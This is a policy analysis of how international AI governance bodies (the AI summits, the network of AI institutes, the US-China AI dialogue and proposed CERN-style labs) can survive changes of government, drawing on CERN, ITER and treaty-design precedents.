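Earmarks can bring in money that would not otherwise come. If the access donors in the example would give nothing without their earmark, refusing their 60 units would leave the body with 40, which the assembly could split evenly to give each programme 20. If the body accepts the earmark, the donors' 60 units pay for access and the assembly can spend its own 40 on loss-of-control research, twice what the research would get under the even split.

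The answer changes if the donors would give a large sum without conditions, because an unrestricted gift of more than 40 units would help the research more than an earmarked gift of 60. Negotiators therefore need to judge whether a donor would refuse to give without conditions.

Earmarks also let willing states fund work that the assembly will not. If a majority refused to fund any research on loss of control, the 10 earmarked units would still support some. A gatekeeper who can keep a subject out of the regular budget may be unable to stop a few governments from paying for it themselves, unless the body's rules require the assembly to approve each gift.

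A cap on donors could reduce the imbalance, but its effect depends on which gifts it covers. Suppose one donor gives 40 of the 60 units for access, and the body limits each donor to 25 in total. If the donor keeps the other 15, access falls to 45 while research stays at 40, so the split is more even only because access has lost money. If the cap applies only to earmarked gifts and the donor gives the 15 without conditions, the assembly can spend 50 on each. A company could evade either cap by giving part of the money through its founder's foundation, so the rule would have to count connected donors together.

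Pooled funds would help only if they covered both subjects. A pool of 60 units for access would stop individual donors from choosing projects or countries, but all 60 would still go to access. Control would also pass to whoever allocates the pool. At the WHO, senior managers allocate thematic funds, so pooling strengthens the secretariat more than the assembly.

Publishing donors' agreements would make their influence easier to see. The WHO already lists gifts by fund and contributor, most recently in *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2025* (2026). The WHO Foundation, which raises private money for the WHO, publishes its contributions, audited accounts and an independent evaluation. Members of an AI body would need to see both the sums and the conditions, including which versions of a model the developer provided, which it refused to provide and whether it could delay a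 report. Some technical details would have to stay confidential, but the fact that a developer refused usually would not.

A levy that moved one-sixth of the access donors' 60 units into the body's general budget would give the assembly the 10 extra units it needs for an even split. The donors might respond by giving less, and overheads would use up some of the levy. Model access cannot be divided in this way. Mandatory testing, which the leaders' call of September 2026 proposed, would take the choice over access away from developers, but only where a government with authority over them was willing to enforce it.

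## Bodies without a treaty: the AI summits and the network of AI institutes

The AI summits have no founding instrument, no fixed membership and no budget of their own. A government offers to host one, pays for it, chooses the subjects and decides whom to invite. The network of national AI institutes and the US-China dialogue on AI are nearly as informal. Governments set these up quickly, and any government can change or drop its part without notice.

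### How each host shaped its summit

The British government invited the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States and China, to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the summit as two separate meetings. All the guests signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing on the second.

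Britain and South Korea kept the same guests and format for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to present frameworks for managing the risks of their models at the next summit, in Paris.

France changed the summit much more. It expected over 90 countries to attend in February 2025 and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and prioritized development and wider access to AI.

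| Summit | Host's main priorities | Main text, and who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration: all 28 guests |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Frontier AI Safety Commitments: companies from several continents |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, culture, innovation, governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, without the United States or Britain |
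| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | Declaration: more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

France had chosen its themes before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the change of government in Washington did not cause the broader agenda. It probably did cause the American refusal to sign, since Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason. Its government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

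Both countries accepted the New Delhi declaration a year later. It was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence that governments had come to agree about the risks of advanced systems.

### Would the proposed reforms bind an unwilling host?

Velasco and colleagues wrote their proposal before the Paris summit but did not post it as a preprint until January 2026. They worried that the summit series would lose its focus on the most capable systems, which no other forum was covering. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Google DeepMind, and organisers of the earlier summits took part in its workshop. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, now directs Britain's AI Security Institute.

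They would divide each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. The suggested core group is 15 countries, including the United States, China and India, plus the European Union. Track 2 would deal with wider public benefits, and the host would set its agenda and could invite many more countries.

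A committee of Track 1 members would decide that track's agenda and keep a multi-year roadmap. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their plans as a "troika", modelled on the European Union's rotating presidency, in which three successive governments agree a common 18-month programme. Track 1 countries would bid to host and choose the winner two years ahead, with the summit moving between regions. A small semi-permanent team would keep records from one summit to the next, and ministers and technical experts would meet between summits.

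But each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces. Suppose the roadmap calls for common rules on reporting AI incidents, and the host's new government opposes them. Even if the committee puts the rules on the agenda and delegates negotiate a draft for two days, the host can leave it out of the summit's results. Shepsle and Weingast found that congressional committees owed much of their power to a similar chance to intervene at the end.

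The two-year lead makes this more likely. If governments serve four-year terms and each host is chosen at a random point in its government's term, half of hosts will have an election before their summit.

The troika would give an unwilling host good advice and full records, but the proposal does not let the other two hosts overrule it. The unwilling government would also be in the troika for the year before its summit and the year after, when it could make the other hosts' work harder. The G20, the group of leading economies, already has a troika, and its priorities still depend heavily on who is in the chair. Britain takes over the G20 from the United States, whose president has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and will make this the main focus of the British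 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The roadmap wouldn't bind the host, but it would remain on record, so anyone could compare it with what the summit produced and see whether the host had dropped any subjects.

Track 1 is the most likely to keep working, because its members could meet in another country between summits. They would need the right to publish agreements in their own name, which the proposal does not give them, and staff whom the host could not dismiss. Velasco and colleagues recommend a semi-permanent team but do not settle who would pay for it. If several governments shared the cost, the team could keep organising meetings even if one of them lost interest.

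Taking more control away from hosts might also weaken the summits, because leaders have less reason to host a meeting, or to work for its success, if they must carry out somebody else's programme. Velasco and colleagues attribute much of the series' early success to presidents and prime ministers who put their own prestige behind a meeting and pressed others for commitments.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It was at Bletchley but is not on the suggested list for Track 1, so under the bidding rule it could not have bid. This conflicts with Velasco and colleagues' recommendation to use neutral venues, because these make it easier for rival powers to attend.

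### The network of AI institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to connect their new AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. Velasco and colleagues list its members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and take less part in them.

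In June 2025, under a new government, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies. No other member of the network had a say in this. The center's methods changed far less than its purpose. It stayed within the same standards agency and continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements.

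Britain had also dropped the word "safety" when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In December the network dropped it too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The narrower focus probably made it easier for the United States to stay, because members can agree on how to measure what a model does without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

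The network's main practical work is joint testing. In 2025, several members tested AI agents in a range of languages. Suppose a model helps with a forbidden request in 10 percent of one institute's tests and 25 percent of another's. By comparing their prompts, settings and scoring, the institutes can find out whether the language caused the difference or one of them counted failures more strictly. Once they have agreed on a method, each can keep using it even if the other leaves the network.

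The Paris Call's common evaluation framework will draw on this work, but the network cannot give its members a right to test anyone's models, so each institute has to obtain access for itself.

### How Britain's institute lost early access and regained it

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never done this before. De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so testing was only partly interrupted.

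Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

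The security reason is plausible. A model unusually good at finding software flaws could help an attacker, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. This would justify a delay but not a permanent refusal. The claim that the policy applied to every new model is harder to assess. That claim fits the British test of Astra only if US authorities had already reviewed Astra.

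It is also uncertain whether the White House's request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC reports that it does, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The accounts give no date for the request, so Anthropic may have made its decision first.

The British government announced in October that its institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers talked to technology executives. Neither explanation comes from the US government, which may have had other reasons, such as having finished its reviews. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,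 minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

The interruption was short, but it may have covered the whole period when early tests of some models would have been useful. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. If both companies had complied with the request, the institute would have regained access in October, too late to find problems in these models before the public could use them.

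A firmer contract between the institute and the companies might not have helped. Business Standard reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026. The government could therefore do more than make a request. To protect its access, Britain would need a commitment from the US government. Neither government has published one. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

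### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials believe such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The two governments held the first exchange in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the exchange.

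Both governments announced a continuing dialogue after President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026".

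Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, it is unclear who would have to call whom and how soon, and whether the other government would have to act.

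The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next exchange. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place or been postponed.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier in November, but at a leaders' meeting, not a session of the dialogue. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. A later government in either country could therefore dispute what the two men had agreed and whether the agreement was binding on it.

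The dialogue is easy to arrange because it is part of the two countries' trade consultations, where senior officials already meet. This also exposes AI safety to unrelated disputes. Two days before the planned exchange, the United States announced a proposed 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* reports that the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. Nothing indicates that the tariff dispute stopped the AI exchange, but either government could easily cancel talks on one subject to protest about the other.

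### What survives a change of government

Informality had advantages in these cases. Companies made the Seoul commitments only six months after Bletchley, while a treaty would probably have taken years. The United States could redirect its institute without leaving the network, so the other members stayed in contact with the country where most frontier developers are based. A treaty that bound the institutes to their original purpose might have led the United States to withdraw, although this cannot be tested.

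Some of the early work also outlasted the governments that started it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published risk frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, even though France had moved the summit's focus elsewhere. The companies had publicly promised to publish them by a set date, so they did not need the new host to ask again. Each company still determined the quality of its own framework, and the summit had no means of enforcing them.

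Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI then built on these commitments. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate models and fine developers. Neither a new summit host nor the US government can repeal that law. But it applies only to models on the European market, and the EU can amend it.

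Permanent staff also helped. Because the British institute had kept its researchers and testing tools, it could start work on new models as soon as access returned. The International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the institute houses, has also continued under later summit hosts. But the British government is as free to cut funding for both as France was to change the summit's agenda.

Even a modest written rule would help with warnings from other governments and access to unreleased models. It could require 60 days' notice before a government interrupts testing, or name an office that must acknowledge an incident alert within a day. Washington could refuse to accept such a rule or break it later. But with notice, the other governments would know that access was about to end and could test the most important models before it did.

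## Whether long mandates and multi-year budgets bind later governments

A government can drop out of a summit or a network of AI institutes without notice. To prevent this, several designers of AI bodies want a long-term treaty and funding promised years ahead. Their usual models are CERN and ITER, which have both outlasted the governments that founded them. But a long treaty does not guarantee a steady budget. The US Congress withheld the country's contribution to ITER about two months after the treaty took effect.

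### What exactly lasts

A body can rest on several long-term commitments at once, and a later government can escape each of them in a different way:

| Commitment | Example | What a later government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a treaty | ITER's 35 years | Withdraw when the treaty permits, or stay and stop paying |
| Term of a mandate | The UN scientific panel's tasks, which the General Assembly may change in 2027 | Win a vote to change or end the tasks |
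| Term of an official | Five years for ITER's Director-General, renewable once | Oppose renewal |
| Pledge | WHO members' promise to raise their dues by 2030–31 | Break the promise, usually without legal penalty |
| Appropriated budget | $240 million for ITER from the US Congress in 2024 | Refuse the next year's money |
| Money already paid in | Cash in the body's own account | Very little, unless it can freeze the account |

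An official's term can outlast the government that approved the appointment. But ITER's Director-General serves a five-year term that can be renewed only if every member agrees, and so has reason to avoid offending any of them as the term nears its end.

In the United States, Congress can authorise spending on a project for several years ahead without committing itself to provide the money, because officials can spend only what it later appropriates. *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, part of the US legal code, authorises $419 million for building ITER in 2024, but Congress appropriated $240 million, or 57 percent of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The authorised sum for 2027 is $411 million, yet the Trump administration has asked Congress to cut the whole US fusion programme by about $40 million, as Marshall reports in *DOE unveils road map to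 develop fusion for electricity* (2026).

### The argument for insulation

Insulation means protecting a body's work from a change in one member's government or policy. The argument that long terms and multi-year money provide it has four premises:

1. A new government inherits the commitments of the old one.
2. Breaking a commitment costs the government more than keeping it.
3. The money arrives without a fresh political decision.
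4. The body can work without the hostile member's active help.

These conditions need not all hold in every case. A body that already has its money and can work alone has little need for a new government to honor earlier commitments. A body that depends on yearly payments and on equipment that only one member makes needs that member's government to accept the obligation and to stand to lose a lot by defaulting.

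### How long a member must stay

Under international law a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it. How much this matters depends on the withdrawal clause.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has no end date. Members could not give notice of withdrawal until September 1961, when it had been in force for seven years. The library record for *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012) lists notices of Yugoslavia's withdrawal in 1961 and Spain's in 1968, without giving reasons. A member that gives notice can now leave at the end of the following calendar year, a wait of between one and two years.

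CERN can bind members more tightly to a single programme. Its Council may set a minimum period of participation, and a spending limit for that period, by a two-thirds vote of all members. A participant must then stay for the full period, but it can veto any change to the period or the limit. An AI body could offer the same terms for a shared data centre. A government that signed up for five years, and any government that succeeded it in that time, would know the most it could owe.

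ITER has stricter rules on withdrawal. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, hosts the project and has no right to withdraw. The other six members could not give notice to leave for the first ten years, until October 2017. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating, its share of the dismantling cost.

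The United States had left ITER once before, when no such treaty existed. In the 1990s it was helping to design the reactor under an agreement that expired in July 1998, when the projected cost had passed $8 billion. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1998) reported that the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, extended American participation by a year. Congress cut US funding for the project from over $50 million to $12.2 million, which was meant to close down the work. Congress also barred another extension without the written consent of its committees, according to AIP's *U.S. May Consider Rejoining ITER* (2002). Some sources date the exit to 1998 and others to 1999 because of Richardson's extension.

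Russia, Japan and the European Union continued with Canada on a cheaper design, expected to cost about $5 billion. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin, in his *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration* (Bush, 2003). AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) attributes the original exit to worries about cost and management. Judged on those concerns, the United States had left a flawed project and rejoined a better one, and a strict withdrawal clause in 1998 might have kept it paying for the worse design.

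While the Bush administration was still deciding, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham wrote that it would proceed carefully because joining "could imply commitment beyond this Administration." A treaty that binds later governments may therefore deter some countries from joining.

### What it costs to stop paying

The ITER treaty took effect on 24 October 2007. The Bush administration had requested $160 million for the project for the 2008 financial year. That December, Congress provided nothing for the American contribution and $10.7 million for related research, according to AIP's *Budget Cycle Closing With Disappointing DOE Science Outcome* (2007). Congress also barred the Department of Energy from using other fusion money to make up the difference.

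The cut came at the end of a dispute over total federal spending that left the department's science budget about $500 million below the request. No new president had taken office, so ITER could lose its money without a government that had campaigned against it. Congress did intend the cut to last the year, however, since it banned moving other funds to ITER.

The United States' legal obligation to ITER remained. In a January 2008 letter published by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL, 2008), Raymond Orbach, the department's under secretary for science, assured ITER's head that the country was "firmly committed to meeting our obligations". In February 2009 congressional negotiators agreed on $124 million for the next financial year. By then the American team had struggled for two years to keep a minimal staff, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

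Senator Lamar Alexander told Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that the United States might incur a $750 million charge by withholding $160 million from ITER, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008). The articles of the ITER agreement contain no such charge. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, but the United States was not withdrawing. Disputes go to consultation or mediation, and to arbitration only if the parties agree. Alexander may have meant the money the country would still owe, since its total commitment was then $1.1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*.

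Even a real penalty deters a government only if it thinks enforcement is likely enough. Suppose a government could save $160 million by defaulting and would owe $750 million if the other members enforced the penalty. If it cared only about the money, it would default unless it thought the chance of enforcement was above 21 percent.

CERN has clearer sanctions. A member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current and the previous year, so a government that stops paying altogether can keep voting for about two years. The Council can also vote, by a two-thirds majority of all members, to end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations. Neither sanction would deter a government that wanted to leave anyway.

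Jobs at home may protect a project better than penalties do. ITER's members contribute much of their share as equipment instead of cash, and Alexander argued that American factories would build most of the US hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion to ITER from 2007 to 2023, a period that spanned four presidencies. The domestic spending probably helped American support recover, although scientific interest and diplomacy would also explain the recovery.

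### How many votes stand between a promise and a payment

CERN, which designers of international AI bodies most often hold up as a model, depends on new political decisions for its funding every year. Its Council sets each member's share of the costs every three years, based on average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. CERN also has a five-year plan, which it updates annually. But management must submit a new budget by 1 September each year, and the Council has to adopt it by two-thirds of the members voting. Many national parliaments then vote on their own contributions.

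CERN is better protected against a single hostile member than against a general loss of support. One government cannot block the budget or change its own share of it. It can refuse to pay, but that would openly breach an agreed formula.

ITER's members adopt its annual budget by weighted voting if they cannot agree, but only within a total that they set unanimously. ITER was first projected to cost $10 billion and to finish construction in 2016. It has since added $10.4 billion in two steps, in 2016 and 2024. A project funded this way needs the consent of every government then in office each time its costs exceed the agreed total.

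### Parts that only one member can supply

Russia's role in ITER shows how contributions in kind tie members together. Russia makes one of ITER's large ring-shaped magnets and the gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel, and carries 9.1 percent of the project. The European Union has kept Russia under extensive sanctions since the invasion of Ukraine, but Russian engineers still work with their European partners on ITER. mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026), which republished a Euronews report, also reports that ITER's rules give members no way to expel another member.

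This cooperation has survived a severe test, but it has also left the project dependent on Russia. If a member that paid 9 percent of the costs in cash stopped paying, the others could replace the money by each giving about 10 percent more. If a member stopped delivering a magnet, the others would need to find another manufacturer. Under the ITER agreement, they also cannot reassign the work without the consent of the members concerned, and the defaulting member could argue that it is one of them.

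An AI laboratory with its own data centres could probably survive the loss of a member that supplied only money. A testing agency is more vulnerable to a withdrawal because money cannot replace access to unreleased models, as the interruption at Britain's AI Security Institute showed. A joint laboratory would face a similar problem if one member controlled the chip supply or hosted the main data centre. ITER forbids its host to withdraw, which formally addresses the risk of losing the host's site, but a host that broke the rule would still control the building.

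### A ten-year pledge that stops after year three

Suppose a government pledges 1 billion a year for ten years to an international AI laboratory, and the other members together pay another 1 billion a year. After three years a new government stops paying. How much the laboratory loses depends on when the money was due:

| Payment schedule | Paid by the end of year three | Last year funded | Never paid |
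|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion each year | 3 billion | Year 3 | 7 billion |
| 3 billion in year one, then 1 billion each year | 5 billion | Year 5 | 5 billion |
| 10 billion in year one | 10 billion | Year 10 | Nothing |

If the member pays annually, the laboratory's income halves in year four. The pledge may have done harm by then, if managers relied on it to sign long contracts for computing power. If the member pays in full at the start, the laboratory has spent 3 billion of the member's money and still has 7 billion, so the new government has nothing to withhold.

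If the laboratory could earn 4 percent a year on unspent money, the founding government could provide 8.4 billion upfront, rather than the full 10 billion, to cover 1 billion at the start of each of the ten years. But it would have to take more than eight years' worth of spending from one budget, which few parliaments would accept for an untested body.

Full payment also means that the member can no longer withhold an instalment when the laboratory deserves to lose it. One remedy would be to place the 10 billion with a trustee outside the member's territory, who would release 1 billion a year unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop the payments. A new government would then be unable to cut off the money on its own.

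The schedule that starts with 3 billion is a compromise. The founding government would pay three years' worth at once instead of ten, and the laboratory would have two years after the default to find other donors or finish its most important work. None of these schedules would secure resources other than money. Even with 7 billion in the bank, the laboratory could run short of chips if the hostile government controlled export licences for them.

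### The European plans for a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has applied the CERN model to AI in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) argued that no European government or company could afford to compete at the frontier alone, and proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out how such an institution would operate.

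Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the proposed body as a joint undertaking, a public-private research body created under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This legal form would be quite different from CERN's. They rejected a new intergovernmental organisation because it would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking for supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed.

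A joint undertaking has some protection from later governments within the EU, because one national government cannot repeal EU law alone. The protection is weaker for Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which Petropoulos and colleagues want as founding members. EuroHPC admits non-EU countries through their association with EU research programmes, and a new British government could end such an arrangement without asking the other members.

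The research would follow the example of ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans before independent experts. Those who succeeded would run programmes lasting five to seven years, with wide freedom to hire people and award grants. In-house teams would do the most sensitive work.

A board with one political representative from each member country would decide strategy and major model releases. It would appoint the executive director, could replace them, and would receive quarterly reports, but it would not handle daily management. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling and releasing models. Votes might depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A large contributor might therefore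 be able to block major decisions, including any needed for later funding.

In this design, the initial budget covers three years, but the chips last about four and the research programmes run for up to seven. About €25 billion of that budget would go to data centres. A centre that opened in year one would need new chips around year five, after the budget had ended. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the initial money to support the first round of programmes. The institution would have to set some of it aside for years four to seven, or directors would need new money halfway through their programmes.

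Petropoulos and colleagues call long-term commitments "essential" but do not specify an amount, period or payment schedule after the third year. They suggest redirecting money from the EU's current long-term budget, which ends in 2027, and expect more freedom in the next one. If the institution started in January 2027, two of its first three years would fall under the next budget.

EU member states agree the long-term budget unanimously, usually for seven years. One new government cannot then cut it alone, so the budget protects funding fairly well against changes of government. While governments are still negotiating it, however, any of them can hold out for changes. The institution would be most exposed during these negotiations, and the blueprint leaves its funding at that point open.

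Petropoulos and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for long-term funding, writing that its members commit to financing it for at least seven years. Under the CERN Convention, this was true only of CERN's first seven years. A country that joined today could give notice of withdrawal much sooner, unless CERN's Council had set a minimum period for a programme the country took part in.

### When the frontier outruns the plan

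A fixed budget can be secure and still become too small. The four largest American technology spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), 77 percent more than in 2025. If this growth lasted three more years, they would be spending about 5.5 times as much, and a laboratory's flat budget would have shrunk by 82 percent relative to theirs. The growth may well slow, but a ten-year budget would have to allow for the possibility that it continues.

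The comparison exaggerates the problem in some respects. The four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud services, and newer chips do more work for the same money. A body that tests models doesn't have to match the cost of training them. Petropoulos and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which achieved strong results with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer does not always win. But if cheaper methods can overtake expensive ones, a fixed plan to buy €25 billion of data centres looks riskier.

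A project's methods can also become outdated before its mandate ends. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers of fusion research think newer technology has overtaken parts of ITER, and that private companies may reach important milestones first. ITER has also had to replace the material on the reactor's inner wall, at a cost of about $1 billion. It has faced these problems even though fusion research changes much more slowly than AI.

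Petropoulos and colleagues propose predefined triggers for changing how their institution governs itself. For example, the institution might require extra approval for releases or stricter vetting of staff once models passed a certain level of capability. This would help with dangers that the founders could describe in advance, but not much with dangers that nobody had anticipated.

ITER is taking longer than its treaty assumed. The 35-year agreement ends in October 2042, and it reserves the last five years for shutting the reactor down unless France agrees to a shorter period. The first projections had experiments starting in 2020, which left about 17 years for research. ITER now expects full operation in 2039, two years after the shutdown should begin.

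The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must agree unanimously to do so by October 2036. Although the term was chosen to protect the project, its expiry therefore gives each member an opportunity to end it. If one government refused an extension, the agreement would expire on schedule, and the members would have to amend it or negotiate a new one, which would also require everyone's consent. If they agreed to the full ten years and again kept the last five for the shutdown, ITER would have about eight years of full operation.

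### Agreements that last because they can end

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that a limited term can make cooperation more durable. Governments often sign an agreement without knowing who will gain most from it. If the agreement is permanent, a government may refuse to sign for fear of a bad deal, or may sign and then break the agreement if the terms turn out badly. A limited term lets governments see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate.

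Suppose a joint laboratory is worth a combined 10 a year to two governments, but they do not know how the gains and losses will be divided. Either A gains 12 and B loses 2 every year, or the reverse, with equal chances. Each government expects to gain 5 a year on average, so both might sign a permanent agreement. If B then finds that it will lose 2 every year, it has good reason to leave, and both end up with nothing.

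If the terms instead expire after five years and both expect to share the benefits equally in the next five, B stays because it expects to gain 25 in the second period after losing 10 in the first. A accepts a smaller share because it would get nothing if B left. The talks have a cost, but B would be better off leaving only if its cost exceeded 15.

Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, did not want to bind themselves permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their civil nuclear industries. The negotiators agreed on a 25-year term, with review conferences every five years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. This is one case, and the end of the Cold War may have made the extension easier. But demanding a permanent treaty at the start might have kept some important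 countries out.

Renegotiation is worthwhile only if governments have learned something since the last talks. If five years of results do not show who benefits, new talks take time and settle little. This argument fits AI imperfectly, because a government might learn a great deal in two years and then find that new systems have made that knowledge obsolete. Frequent talks would keep the terms current, but they would also let every new government reopen them.

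The default outcome if members cannot agree matters as much as the date set for their decision. Under a sunset clause, the body ends unless members renew it, so its opponents need only prevent agreement. Under a review clause, members must meet and consider changes, but the body continues if they cannot agree. ITER has a sunset clause, and any member can let it take effect by refusing an extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required a decision after 25 years, but a majority of the parties could make that decision, so a few hostile governments could not end the treaty.

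Review clauses have the opposite weakness, because members who benefit from the present terms can take part in a review and refuse to agree to any changes, much as the United States tried to prolong Intelsat's interim terms.

An AI body could use different defaults for different powers. The secretariat, the members' dues and the basic right to test models could continue indefinitely, with a review every three years. A sunset clause would suit emergency powers better, such as a Director-General's right to tighten limits without a vote, because those who want to keep an exceptional power should have to win support for it. The list of required tests needs frequent revision, but a sunset clause would be dangerous there, because a government that disliked strict testing could block the renewal and let the tests expire. If the old list instead stayed in force until a majority voted to change it,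 that government would have to persuade other members.

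## What happens when a member government turns against a body

A government that turns against an international body can withdraw, or it can remain a member and stop paying, leave its seat empty, block appointments or obstruct decisions. Formal withdrawal usually gives the other members months to prepare, while these other actions may come without warning.

### Leaving, and doing harm without leaving

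Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026). During that time a government can bargain or change its mind. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for the country, and dropped the threat before the notice period ended. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave.

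A member government can withhold its dues without notice. It usually keeps its vote for some time after falling into arrears, so it can oppose a body's programme while refusing to pay for it.

A member's absence does the most damage when a body cannot act without everyone present. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its rotating presidency. Algerian officials tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, but the meeting collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. According to *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018), the full membership did not meet again until 2012. Libya and Morocco had obstructed the organisation for years without leaving it.

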